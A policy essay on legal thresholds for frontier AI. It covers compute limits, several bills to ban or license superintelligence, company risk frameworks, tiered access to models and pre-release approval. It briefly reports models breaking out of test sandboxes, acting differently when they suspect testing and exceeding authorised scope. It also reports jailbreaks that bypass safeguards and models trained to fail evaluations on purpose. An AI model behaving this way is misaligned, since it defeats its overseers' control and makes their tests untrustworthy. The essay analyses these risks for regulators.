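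The defence of compute thresholds would be much weaker if a model that crossed one could no longer be a commercial product. A state that took custody of every model trained with more than 10^26 operations would take many harmless ones, and their owners could lose billions. Developers would also have a strong reason to avoid the threshold. They could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and look for better methods, distil a larger model abroad, or use the compute after training instead. Some would do this under the present laws, but few would redesign a model just to avoid writing a report.

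Even as a filter, the threshold needs regular revision. In the EU, the Commission must amend it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described 10^25 as an initial figure meant to capture the most advanced models. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, did not change this figure, which remains in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The Commission would have reason to raise the threshold as more models cross it, but also to lower it as training becomes more efficient.

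California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to change the definitions. It has to favour tests that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, so it may choose compute again. The legislature would still have to pass any change. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a large developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power. New York's new AI office will first report on possible updates in 2028, and Illinois's emergency management agency by 2029. If the threefold rate held from mid-2026, by January 2029 a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

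## Legal thresholds based on capability or harm

Training compute is easy to count, but it is weak evidence of what a model can do. Several bills in the United States and Britain, none of them yet law, would instead set thresholds according to a model's abilities or the harm it could cause. The strictest would ban artificial superintelligence and imprison people who build it, so their definitions of it would determine which systems are illegal to build.

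### What a legal definition must achieve

Schuett's six requirements for a legal definition apply to these bills too. He treats ease of application and flexibility as good practice, but most of the others, such as precision, come from constitutional law or general legal principles. EU law, for instance, must be proportionate, so its definitions must not cover too much. It must also let people know exactly what their obligations are. A law that breaches such principles can be invalid.

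Schuett doubts that any definition of AGI can meet the requirements. AGI's distinguishing feature is the generality of its intelligence, and he expects any legal description of that to be highly vague. Legislators could leave judges to work out the meaning case by case, but judges would then have to solve the same problem, as he says of the term "AI".

Schuett suggests that legislators define more specific abilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". This definition still seems too broad, because a chess program that improves by playing against itself would meet it. Schuett accepts that a single ability rarely identifies a danger. Industrial robots and vending machines can both move physical objects, for example, but they pose very different risks. He therefore prefers definitions that combine several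 elements, such as a particular technique and a particular use.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), as the bill is called, defines artificial superintelligence by three traits:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
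- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks".
- It can potentially change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get round human control, which would pose "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

A system must have all three traits, or be easy to modify to have them. Because a system only needs to match people, the bill's "superintelligence" could include what many researchers call AGI. The self-modification trait is especially hard to test because it combines "potentially" with "could plausibly", so officials would have to judge whether something might be possible.

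This vagueness does little damage, because the bill sets no penalty for building superintelligence. The definition only guides the Department of Energy, which would study whether AI systems could reach that point and would draw up options for Congress, including nationalisation. The department would also collect data on "adverse" incidents, including any in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that wording is broad enough to include a chatbot giving a long answer when the user asked for a short one.

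The bill's only ban on deployment depends on training compute. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join the department's testing programme and hand over whatever the department needed for it, which could include the weights. A developer that released such a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. Developers that complied could release their models regardless of the test results.

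In March 2026 Senator Blackburn became a cosponsor of the bill, which was then before the Senate Commerce Committee, where she is a member. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but that opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban artificial superintelligence permanently. When they announced their bill on 3 September 2026, they had not yet released its full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), but their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New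 Federal Agency*, described superintelligence differently.

| | Summary of 3 September | Press release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Capabilities that "match or exceed" theirs | An AI that "exceeds" them |
| Range | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Alternative test | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

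A system needs to meet either the comparison with people or the alternative test. To see how much the comparison changed, suppose that cognitive work divides neatly into 100 domains:

- A system equals people in 90 domains and beats them in none. The 3 September wording covers it and the 23 September wording does not.
- A system beats people in 40 domains and is useless in the other 60. It probably has "a broad range", so the earlier wording covers it, but 40 is not "most".
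- A system beats people in 60 domains. Both versions cover it.
- A system beats people in five domains. Neither version covers it, unless those five are enough to disempower humanity.

The summary's wording would therefore ban AGI, while the later wording would leave AGI legal and ban only systems beyond it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on the day the summary appeared, and a prosecutor could have argued that the model already matched people across a broad range of tasks. That argument would be much harder to make under the later wording. Neither version specifies which people to compare a system with, and several of DeepMind's levels differ on that point.

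*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a 3 September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence" and on systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. According to the summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of those dangerous abilities, so a developer could repair a system that had them and keep it.

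The bill would also affect systems well short of superintelligence. Work on advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a model review process. Companies would then need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models that met the bill's criteria, and approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. It would also supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence.

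People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets. Sanders and Casar also propose a "corporate death penalty", which would dissolve a company, cancel its charter and permanently end its business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

The bill was still in committee in early November. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump said of AI at the United Nations, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Like S. 2938, the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January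 2027.

### A billion dollars or fifty people

The AI company Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress that does not depend on how intelligent a model is. Under the draft, which the law firm Baker Botts describes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if two conditions held:

- The model creates a risk, foreseeable and close in time, that damage will exceed $1 billion or that over 50 people will die or suffer serious injury.
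- The risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

Only the Department of Commerce could seek to halt the model, by asking a federal judge in Washington. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review developers regularly and report any imminent risk of the listed kinds within 72 hours.

This test is close to the reason for restricting a model, and it can be applied before a disaster happens. But much would depend on how likely the harm must be. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage, the expected damage would be $500 million, which is below the threshold, but the possible damage would be fifty times the threshold. A judge would have to decide which figure to use.

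The list of causes is also short. It would not cover a model that helped someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon, or one that gave its owner overwhelming political power. Anthropic would be subject to the law, so it has an interest in a high threshold and a short list. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents the leading developers recently disclosed had caused damage on that scale.

Senate negotiators are working on a different arrangement, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks are among John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat involved. Their bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged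 unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had published no text by 14 September, so nobody outside the talks could tell what "unsafe" would mean.

Under Anthropic's draft, a model would normally stay available while the department tried to persuade the judge, so the public would bear the risk of a mistake until the case was decided. Under the senators' plan, the model would probably stay off the market while the company tried to persuade the judge, so a six-month case would cost the company six months of sales.

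### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, wrote the bill. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, such private members' bills very rarely become law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) says that members often propose them to draw attention to an issue.

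ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence entirely by its possible effect. A system qualifies if it can cause serious damage to national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Sobel had earlier proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Its definition required superintelligence to be able, among other things, to "upend international stability" (ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*), which would be even harder to test in a laboratory.

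The bill's practical effect depends mostly on a list of four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill independently, but it still qualifies if people do no more than supply resources or carry out its instructions. Ministers could add skills to the list with Parliament's approval.

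ControlAI's draft would make it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly. Work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. If a company trained a model to break into networks by itself so that hospitals could find their weak points, its managers could face life imprisonment, even though the model could not defeat an army.

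The company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. For a company with a turnover of £40 billion, the maximum fine would be £4 billion. The court would also have to confiscate the model's weights and every copy, and normally order their destruction.

### Three test cases

Three hypothetical systems show what each definition covers. The first designs pathogens better than any expert but can do nothing else. The second has average human skill at almost every cognitive task. The third is a group of AI agents that together can break into power grids and government networks, although no single agent meets the definition.

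| Definition | Pathogen designer | Broad system of average skill | Group of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | No, because it equals people in too few domains | Yes, if it also works autonomously for long periods and might change itself to get round human control | Unclear |
| Sanders–Casar, 3 September | Probably not, because designing a pathogen is not the same as carrying out a takeover | Yes | Unclear |
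| Sanders–Casar, 23 September | Possibly, if its pathogens could destroy humanity | No, because it does not exceed people | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes, if the risk is near-term and a large developer made it | No, unless it creates one of the listed risks | Yes, if the likely harm is large enough and the judge treats the group as one model |
| British bill, superintelligence | Probably not | No | Yes, if the court treats the group as one system |
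| British bill, precursor skills | Yes | Possibly, because the list sets no minimum level of skill | Unclear |

The pathogen designer might be the most dangerous of the three, but a test of general ability misses it. Sanders and Casar try to close this gap with separate provisions. Casar says their bill would immediately halt the development of AI that can create biochemical weapons or develop new AI in place of people. Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons directly, but the rules in the policy framework behind it apply only to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI income or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A small biotechnology company with the same pathogen designer would be exempt.

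Whether the law should cover the system of average skill depends on the reason for having a threshold. One copy would be no better at making weapons than an ordinary person, so weapons control gives little reason to cover it. But a company that ran fifty million copies would have a larger workforce than most countries, and concern about private power would then be a strong reason for the law to apply.

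Groups of agents are a practical problem for these thresholds, since a large group carried out the attack on Hugging Face. S. 2938 defines superintelligence as a kind of "artificial intelligence", which might include a group. But the department would test AI systems, and the bill defines an "AI system" as "a particular model, program, or tool". If every agent runs on the same model, a lawyer could argue that the model "can easily be modified" to reach the threshold, because running many copies together is a simple change. That argument fails if the agents run on models from five different companies, and each company could truthfully say that its own model was below the threshold.

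Legislators could define a system to include any set of models that work together, but this would also cover a bank's fraud detector, translation tool and customer chatbot. The definition would need a further condition, such as a shared goal or a common operator. Under ControlAI's draft, ministers would only have to include the risk from the "aggregation or coalescence of capabilities" in a yearly report.

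### Rules whose breach shows only afterwards

Lawyers can object that developers could not reliably obey a ban based on the British definition of superintelligence, because they could not check in advance whether a system met it. A driver can obey a speed limit by watching the speedometer, but could not reliably obey a law against driving at any speed that turns out to cause a crash. The British definition depends on whether a system could defeat the police and the army, and a developer cannot stage that conflict to find out. If the system does defeat them, there may be no court left to enforce the ban. The Sanders–Casar test of whether an AI could destroy or disempower humanity has the same weakness.

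In the United States a criminal law must also give fair notice of what it forbids. Schuett quotes the Supreme Court's 1926 rule that a law denies due process if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". In that case, *Connally v. General Construction Co.*, an Oklahoma law punished contractors on public works for paying less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". The contractors could not tell which of several rates applied or how far the locality extended.

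A developer could raise similar doubts about "human cognitive performance" and "most domains", since it would not know whether to compare its model with an average adult or a professor, or whether to count chemistry as one domain or twenty. American courts require criminal laws to be clearer than civil ones, so a possible 20-year sentence makes these doubts more serious. The nearly identical wording in S. 2938 is less open to challenge because no punishment depends on it.

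The requirement of fair notice does not fully solve the problem with thresholds based on outcomes, however. The phrase "overthrowing the federal government" is reasonably clear, so the developer knows what the law forbids, but it cannot tell whether its model could do it. A court might decide that the law gave fair notice and that the developer misjudged the facts.

Criminal law often punishes people for misjudging a risk. A builder who ignores obvious cracks in a wall may be guilty of manslaughter if it falls and kills someone, even though he could not be certain that it would fall. ControlAI's draft takes a similar approach to recklessness. The test is whether there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, and whether a reasonable person with the developer's knowledge, expertise and resources at the time would have gone ahead.

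But builders have centuries of experience with walls, while no one has built a superintelligence. Competent researchers disagree about how close any model is to becoming one, so it is hard to say what a "reasonable" developer would do. The draft deals with this partly by presuming a substantial risk whenever the work has materially improved a precursor skill. It also requires ministers to prescribe precautions, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data. Breaking those rules would normally be enough to prove recklessness if the breach was connected with the risk. Ministers would also have to create a self-reporting scheme, so that developers who had taken the proper measures could report an accidental result without fear of prosecution.

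### Lists of dangerous abilities

Legislators can avoid much of the uncertainty by banning or restricting specific abilities. A developer can test whether its model breaks into a practice network without help, but not whether it could overthrow a government. Restricting specific abilities also covers the pathogen designer. Schuett gives essentially this advice, and both the British bill and the Sanders–Casar bill follow it in part.

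A list of abilities also needs a threshold for each one. The British draft's threshold is a "material" improvement, meaning one that a qualified expert would consider a meaningful increase. Two experts could easily disagree about that. A more exact rule might apply when a model completed a specified attack in at least 20 of 100 attempts, using the best harness reasonably available. Developers could test their own models against this rule. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, and officials would have to revise the test as networks and models changed.

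Lists of dangerous abilities also cover useful work. A model that can attack a hospital's network can also find the security holes the hospital needs to fix. A law could permit the ability under supervision and restrict who may use it, which would be less drastic than the criminal offence ControlAI proposes. Lists can also miss new dangers, because legislators can include only the abilities they have thought of.

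Fair notice can conflict with good testing, because if officials publish every question, developers can train a model to fail on purpose and appear harmless. ControlAI's draft would let inspectors test a model without the developer watching and keep the detailed results secret. S. 2938 also provides for classified tests. A regulator could reasonably publish the ability being tested and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret, as schools do with exams.

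### Approval before release

Under an approval system, a developer has to know whether it has permission, which is far easier than knowing whether its model is superintelligent. The Sanders–Casar bill would require companies to get approval before deploying advanced models. If a company deployed a model without approval, a prosecutor would not have to prove how the model compared with humanity. The regulator could weigh evidence that is too complicated to write into a statute, including how several agents behave together.

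An official order can give equally clear notice. ControlAI's draft would let a minister issue an emergency direction when a precursor skill was reaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. The direction would have to identify the activity or system and set out the evidence. It could last six months and the minister could renew it, whether or not the developer had broken any rule. Disobeying it would be a crime with a maximum sentence of two years.

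An approval system still needs a definition, because developers must know which models to submit. A compute threshold could serve as a first filter, and a list of abilities could cover smaller or narrower systems. Approval at release would come too late to prevent harm during training or testing, as happened at Hugging Face, so developers of the most capable models might also need permission before those stages.

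The regulator would also need to publish its criteria, or its decisions could be as unpredictable as a vague criminal law. But developers would know the regulator's decision before they acted. If the regulator wrongly refused a model, the company would lose time and revenue while it appealed, but nobody would go to prison for misjudging what the law allowed.

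## Models sold to some customers and withheld from others

OpenAI and Anthropic already limit who may use their most capable models, without waiting for such laws. Each company has published thresholds for dangerous abilities and decides for itself when a model has crossed one. In 2026 they sold some models to everyone, but with certain functions blocked, and offered others only to approved organisations. OpenAI also kept one model off the market.

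### OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks

OpenAI's thresholds are part of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks that the company wrote for itself. The framework has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these tests:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that use them.
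- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, oversees the policy and recommends safeguards. Neither the High nor the Critical level rules out a sale, but OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it must also do this during development, even if it never plans a release.

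In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was weak evidence by itself because the model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. In that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer once the browser opened a single file.

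On 1 September, Astra became the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, and the company began releasing it two days later. It had already paused some training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face attack had made better safeguards more urgent.

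Most customers get Astra with its strongest cyber functions blocked. A small group of testers got those functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate monitoring software would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

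Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Astra was still on general sale in November, when Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* described it as the main competitor to Anthropic's new model.

### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

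Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains two thresholds for these weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2.

- **CB-1, known weapons.** The model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2, new weapons.** The model can replace rare experts. With its help, a well-funded team could design, test, prepare and spread a new weapon, when it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

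Anthropic's specialists assess the risks, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee, make the final decision. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on how risky rival models are. Outside review is required if the Trust asks for it, or if Anthropic heavily redacts a report on a model that has crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research.

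At CB-1, Anthropic screens requests for dangerous content, pays outsiders to find jailbreaks and protects the weights from theft. At CB-2, it would apply protections that are at least as strong to more uses of the model and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It could keep selling the model in both cases.

Deciding whether a model has reached CB-2 takes considerable judgement, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models shows. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant disease specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests the model can make up for missing expertise. But no expert who tested it for weapons work rated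 it equal to a world-leading specialist, and it rarely produced new ideas.

Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It still kept the wider biology safeguards it had chosen for the previous model, so concluding that the model had reached CB-2 would probably have changed little for customers.

According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company had reworded CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released that previous model. The older wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic described the change as a clarification (ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*). The new test looks harder to meet, because a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing a leading specialist. Anthropic needed no outsider's permission to change the wording, though the timing does not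 prove that it did so to suit its next model.

### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic offered a model called Claude Mythos Preview only to selected security teams and companies that maintain critical software. On 9 June it released the model's successor under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the organisations that already had the preview. Both used the same underlying model and had the same price.

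Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in their safeguards. When a Fable 5 user asked about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or appeared to be attempting distillation, separate AI systems called classifiers usually passed the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. The classifiers did this in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable 5 performed almost exactly like Mythos 5. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5.

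Anthropic has kept this division through two further versions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the arrangement in November:

| Route to the November model | Who may use it | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anyone | Most tasks, but a weaker model answers high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research requests |
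| Claude Security | All business customers on the Claude Enterprise plan | Scan their code for flaws and track repairs |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that pass a verification programme | Security or life sciences work with looser safeguards |

On 30 November, Anthropic also opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). In eight months, access to this class of model had grown from a few selected organisations to any that could pass the checks.

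The same weights underlie a consumer service and a controlled tool, but are not themselves for sale to anyone. A law that barred the whole model from ordinary trade would remove Fable along with Mythos, though most Fable users never ask for anything the safeguards block. Fable could stay on sale, and a hospital's security team could still use the stronger version, if the law distinguished between buyers and between functions. Defenders seem to benefit from access to the stronger version. An engineer at Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mozilla's measures of flaws found compared with the September version.

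This solution depends on the safeguards. Fable and Mythos share their weights, so anyone who stole them would get the abilities of both. A customer with a good enough jailbreak could get some of Mythos's abilities through Fable. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But it said that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one, and that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

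### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes to the Department of Commerce, barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

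The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. For one flaw, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could use it. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. But this account comes from the company that lost sales, and the government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

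Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the older preview throughout, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access.

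A government had thus taken a consumer service off the market within hours, without any law on AI models. It could do so only because Anthropic hosted the model. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost the model too, which shows that a seller can withhold a model from some customers only if it can tell them apart from the rest.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak. But it said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

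### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June, ten days before the suspension, the United States had adopted a voluntary approach. The executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" relies on developers to share advanced models with the government before release, and provides for a clearinghouse where federal agencies can exchange information about software flaws.

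Anthropic has promised to give designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. The agencies can test the models and their safeguards with help from Anthropic's staff. The company will also report serious jailbreaks and supply computing power for government research. Since sharing is voluntary, a competitor could decline without breaking the order.

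Early testing did not protect Fable 5 from suspension. Anthropic had worked with the government to test the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this testing was not approval, and officials could still object once the model was on sale. Mandatory approval could give a developer more certainty, as long as it limited the grounds on which officials could later change their minds.

### Models withheld from every customer

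Vetting customers reduces misuse, but it does little to prevent harm that a model causes without being asked. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Even trustworthy customers would have had this problem. OpenAI nevertheless continued the series with GPT-6.2.

Withholding a model from release protects customers, but the developer can still run it, and the Hugging Face attack happened during testing. Anthropic therefore checks whether its models break out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. In more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weak sandbox, Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox 39% of the time, and Mythos 5.2 did so 3.1% of the time. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models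 to suspect that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in real use.

Google announced another model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September with restricted initial access, 9to5Google reported. A developer may limit a launch even if it doesn't consider the model dangerous. Anthropic, for example, planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks because it might not have enough computing capacity. Argon is comparable to Mythos only if Google restricted it because of its capabilities.

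### Rules that the seller can change

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set much firmer limits. The October 2024 version allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

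Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026. It now promises to delay only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research, and only in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
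- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. It would then delay until its own protections were as good.

The company says it would also seriously consider pausing in other circumstances. It argues for the change on the grounds that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. This is a reasonable argument for a single company, but it means the promise is weakest when competition is closest. A public rule that bound all the competitors would not have that weakness.

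Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. The board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes a record of them, so outsiders can at least see what changed. In August, while OpenAI was still deciding whether Astra was Critical, it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). The new rules may well be stricter, but OpenAI will again write them and be the first to judge its models against them.

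California's SB 53 limits this freedom only slightly, because a developer may revise the framework it has to follow. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and the EU's rules, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

Commercial pressure can also change the safeguards while the thresholds stay the same. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and said that protection was just as strong. Customers will welcome fewer blocks, but the drop could mean either that the classifiers make fewer mistakes or that they let more dangerous requests through. An independent tester would have to try dangerous requests to find out which.

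### A lead of about four months

Withholding a model works only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. If that lag applied to dangerous abilities, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview by about August 2026 and Mythos 5 by October, and would match Astra in early January 2027. These dates are rough, since a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, may reach open-weight models sooner or later than general ability does.

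Four months can still be valuable in cybersecurity, because defenders with early access can find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar tool. Mozilla's engineer said that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer flaws in Firefox. The delay helps less against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than repairing a browser. Blocking distillation might lengthen the delay.

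Once another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, a customer whom Anthropic or OpenAI has turned away can download them and remove the safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI cannot prevent this through their policies, which do not bind other companies. A government that wanted to control an ability for years would have to restrict publication as well as sale, and get cooperation from other countries where developers publish weights.

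## Private ownership under licence, charter or strict liability

A government could impose such limits on every developer and still leave the models privately owned. It could require approval for each model before release, grant charters to the companies, regulate them as public utilities, or make them pay for all the harm their systems cause. Each of these arrangements already exists in other industries.

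### Approval before release

In most countries a company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this in stages:

1. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then applies to try it on people. Trials may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
2. The company runs the trials, usually in three phases.
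3. It submits the results, which have to show that the drug is safe and works for a particular condition. The FDA approves the drug for that use or refuses.
4. After approval the company reports side effects, and the FDA can withdraw its approval.

When the evidence is unclear, a drug stays off the market because the seller has to prove its case, while an ordinary product stays on sale until someone shows that it is defective.

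The same stages could apply to a powerful model. The developer would need permission before any test in which the model might access external computers, and again before release. The regulator could also specify who may use the model and for what. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos could then get different approvals even though they have the same weights.

Aircraft certification shows how hard it is to regulate updates. The US aviation regulator certifies an aircraft's design, and the manufacturer needs further approval for a major change. For the 737 MAX, a new version of an old design, the regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Hosted models change far more often than aircraft, so an AI regulator would face even more pressure to let developers check their own updates.

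A developer may also be unable to prove that a general-purpose model is safe. A drug trial tests one drug against one condition, but people use a model for almost anything, and its worst failures may be very rare. If a model passes all of n independent tests, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. A model that met that standard could still fail almost 1,000 times a day if it handled a billion daily requests. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

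Aviation regulators have a partial answer to this problem. They expect a fault that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No programme of test flights could show this, so engineers analyse how each part can fail and what would back it up. An AI developer could make a similar case based on its containment, monitoring and access controls. The case would be weaker, because engineers understand an engine much better than anyone understands a model's weights. The regulator could respond by approving only narrow uses.

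Delay is another drawback of requiring approval before sale. The FDA aims to decide on most standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them. If AI approval took as long and open-weight models stayed about four months behind the frontier, an open-weight model of similar ability could be available six months before the approved model went on sale. The requirement would therefore have to cover the publication of weights, and it would work poorly if other countries did not adopt it.

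### Audits in two House bills

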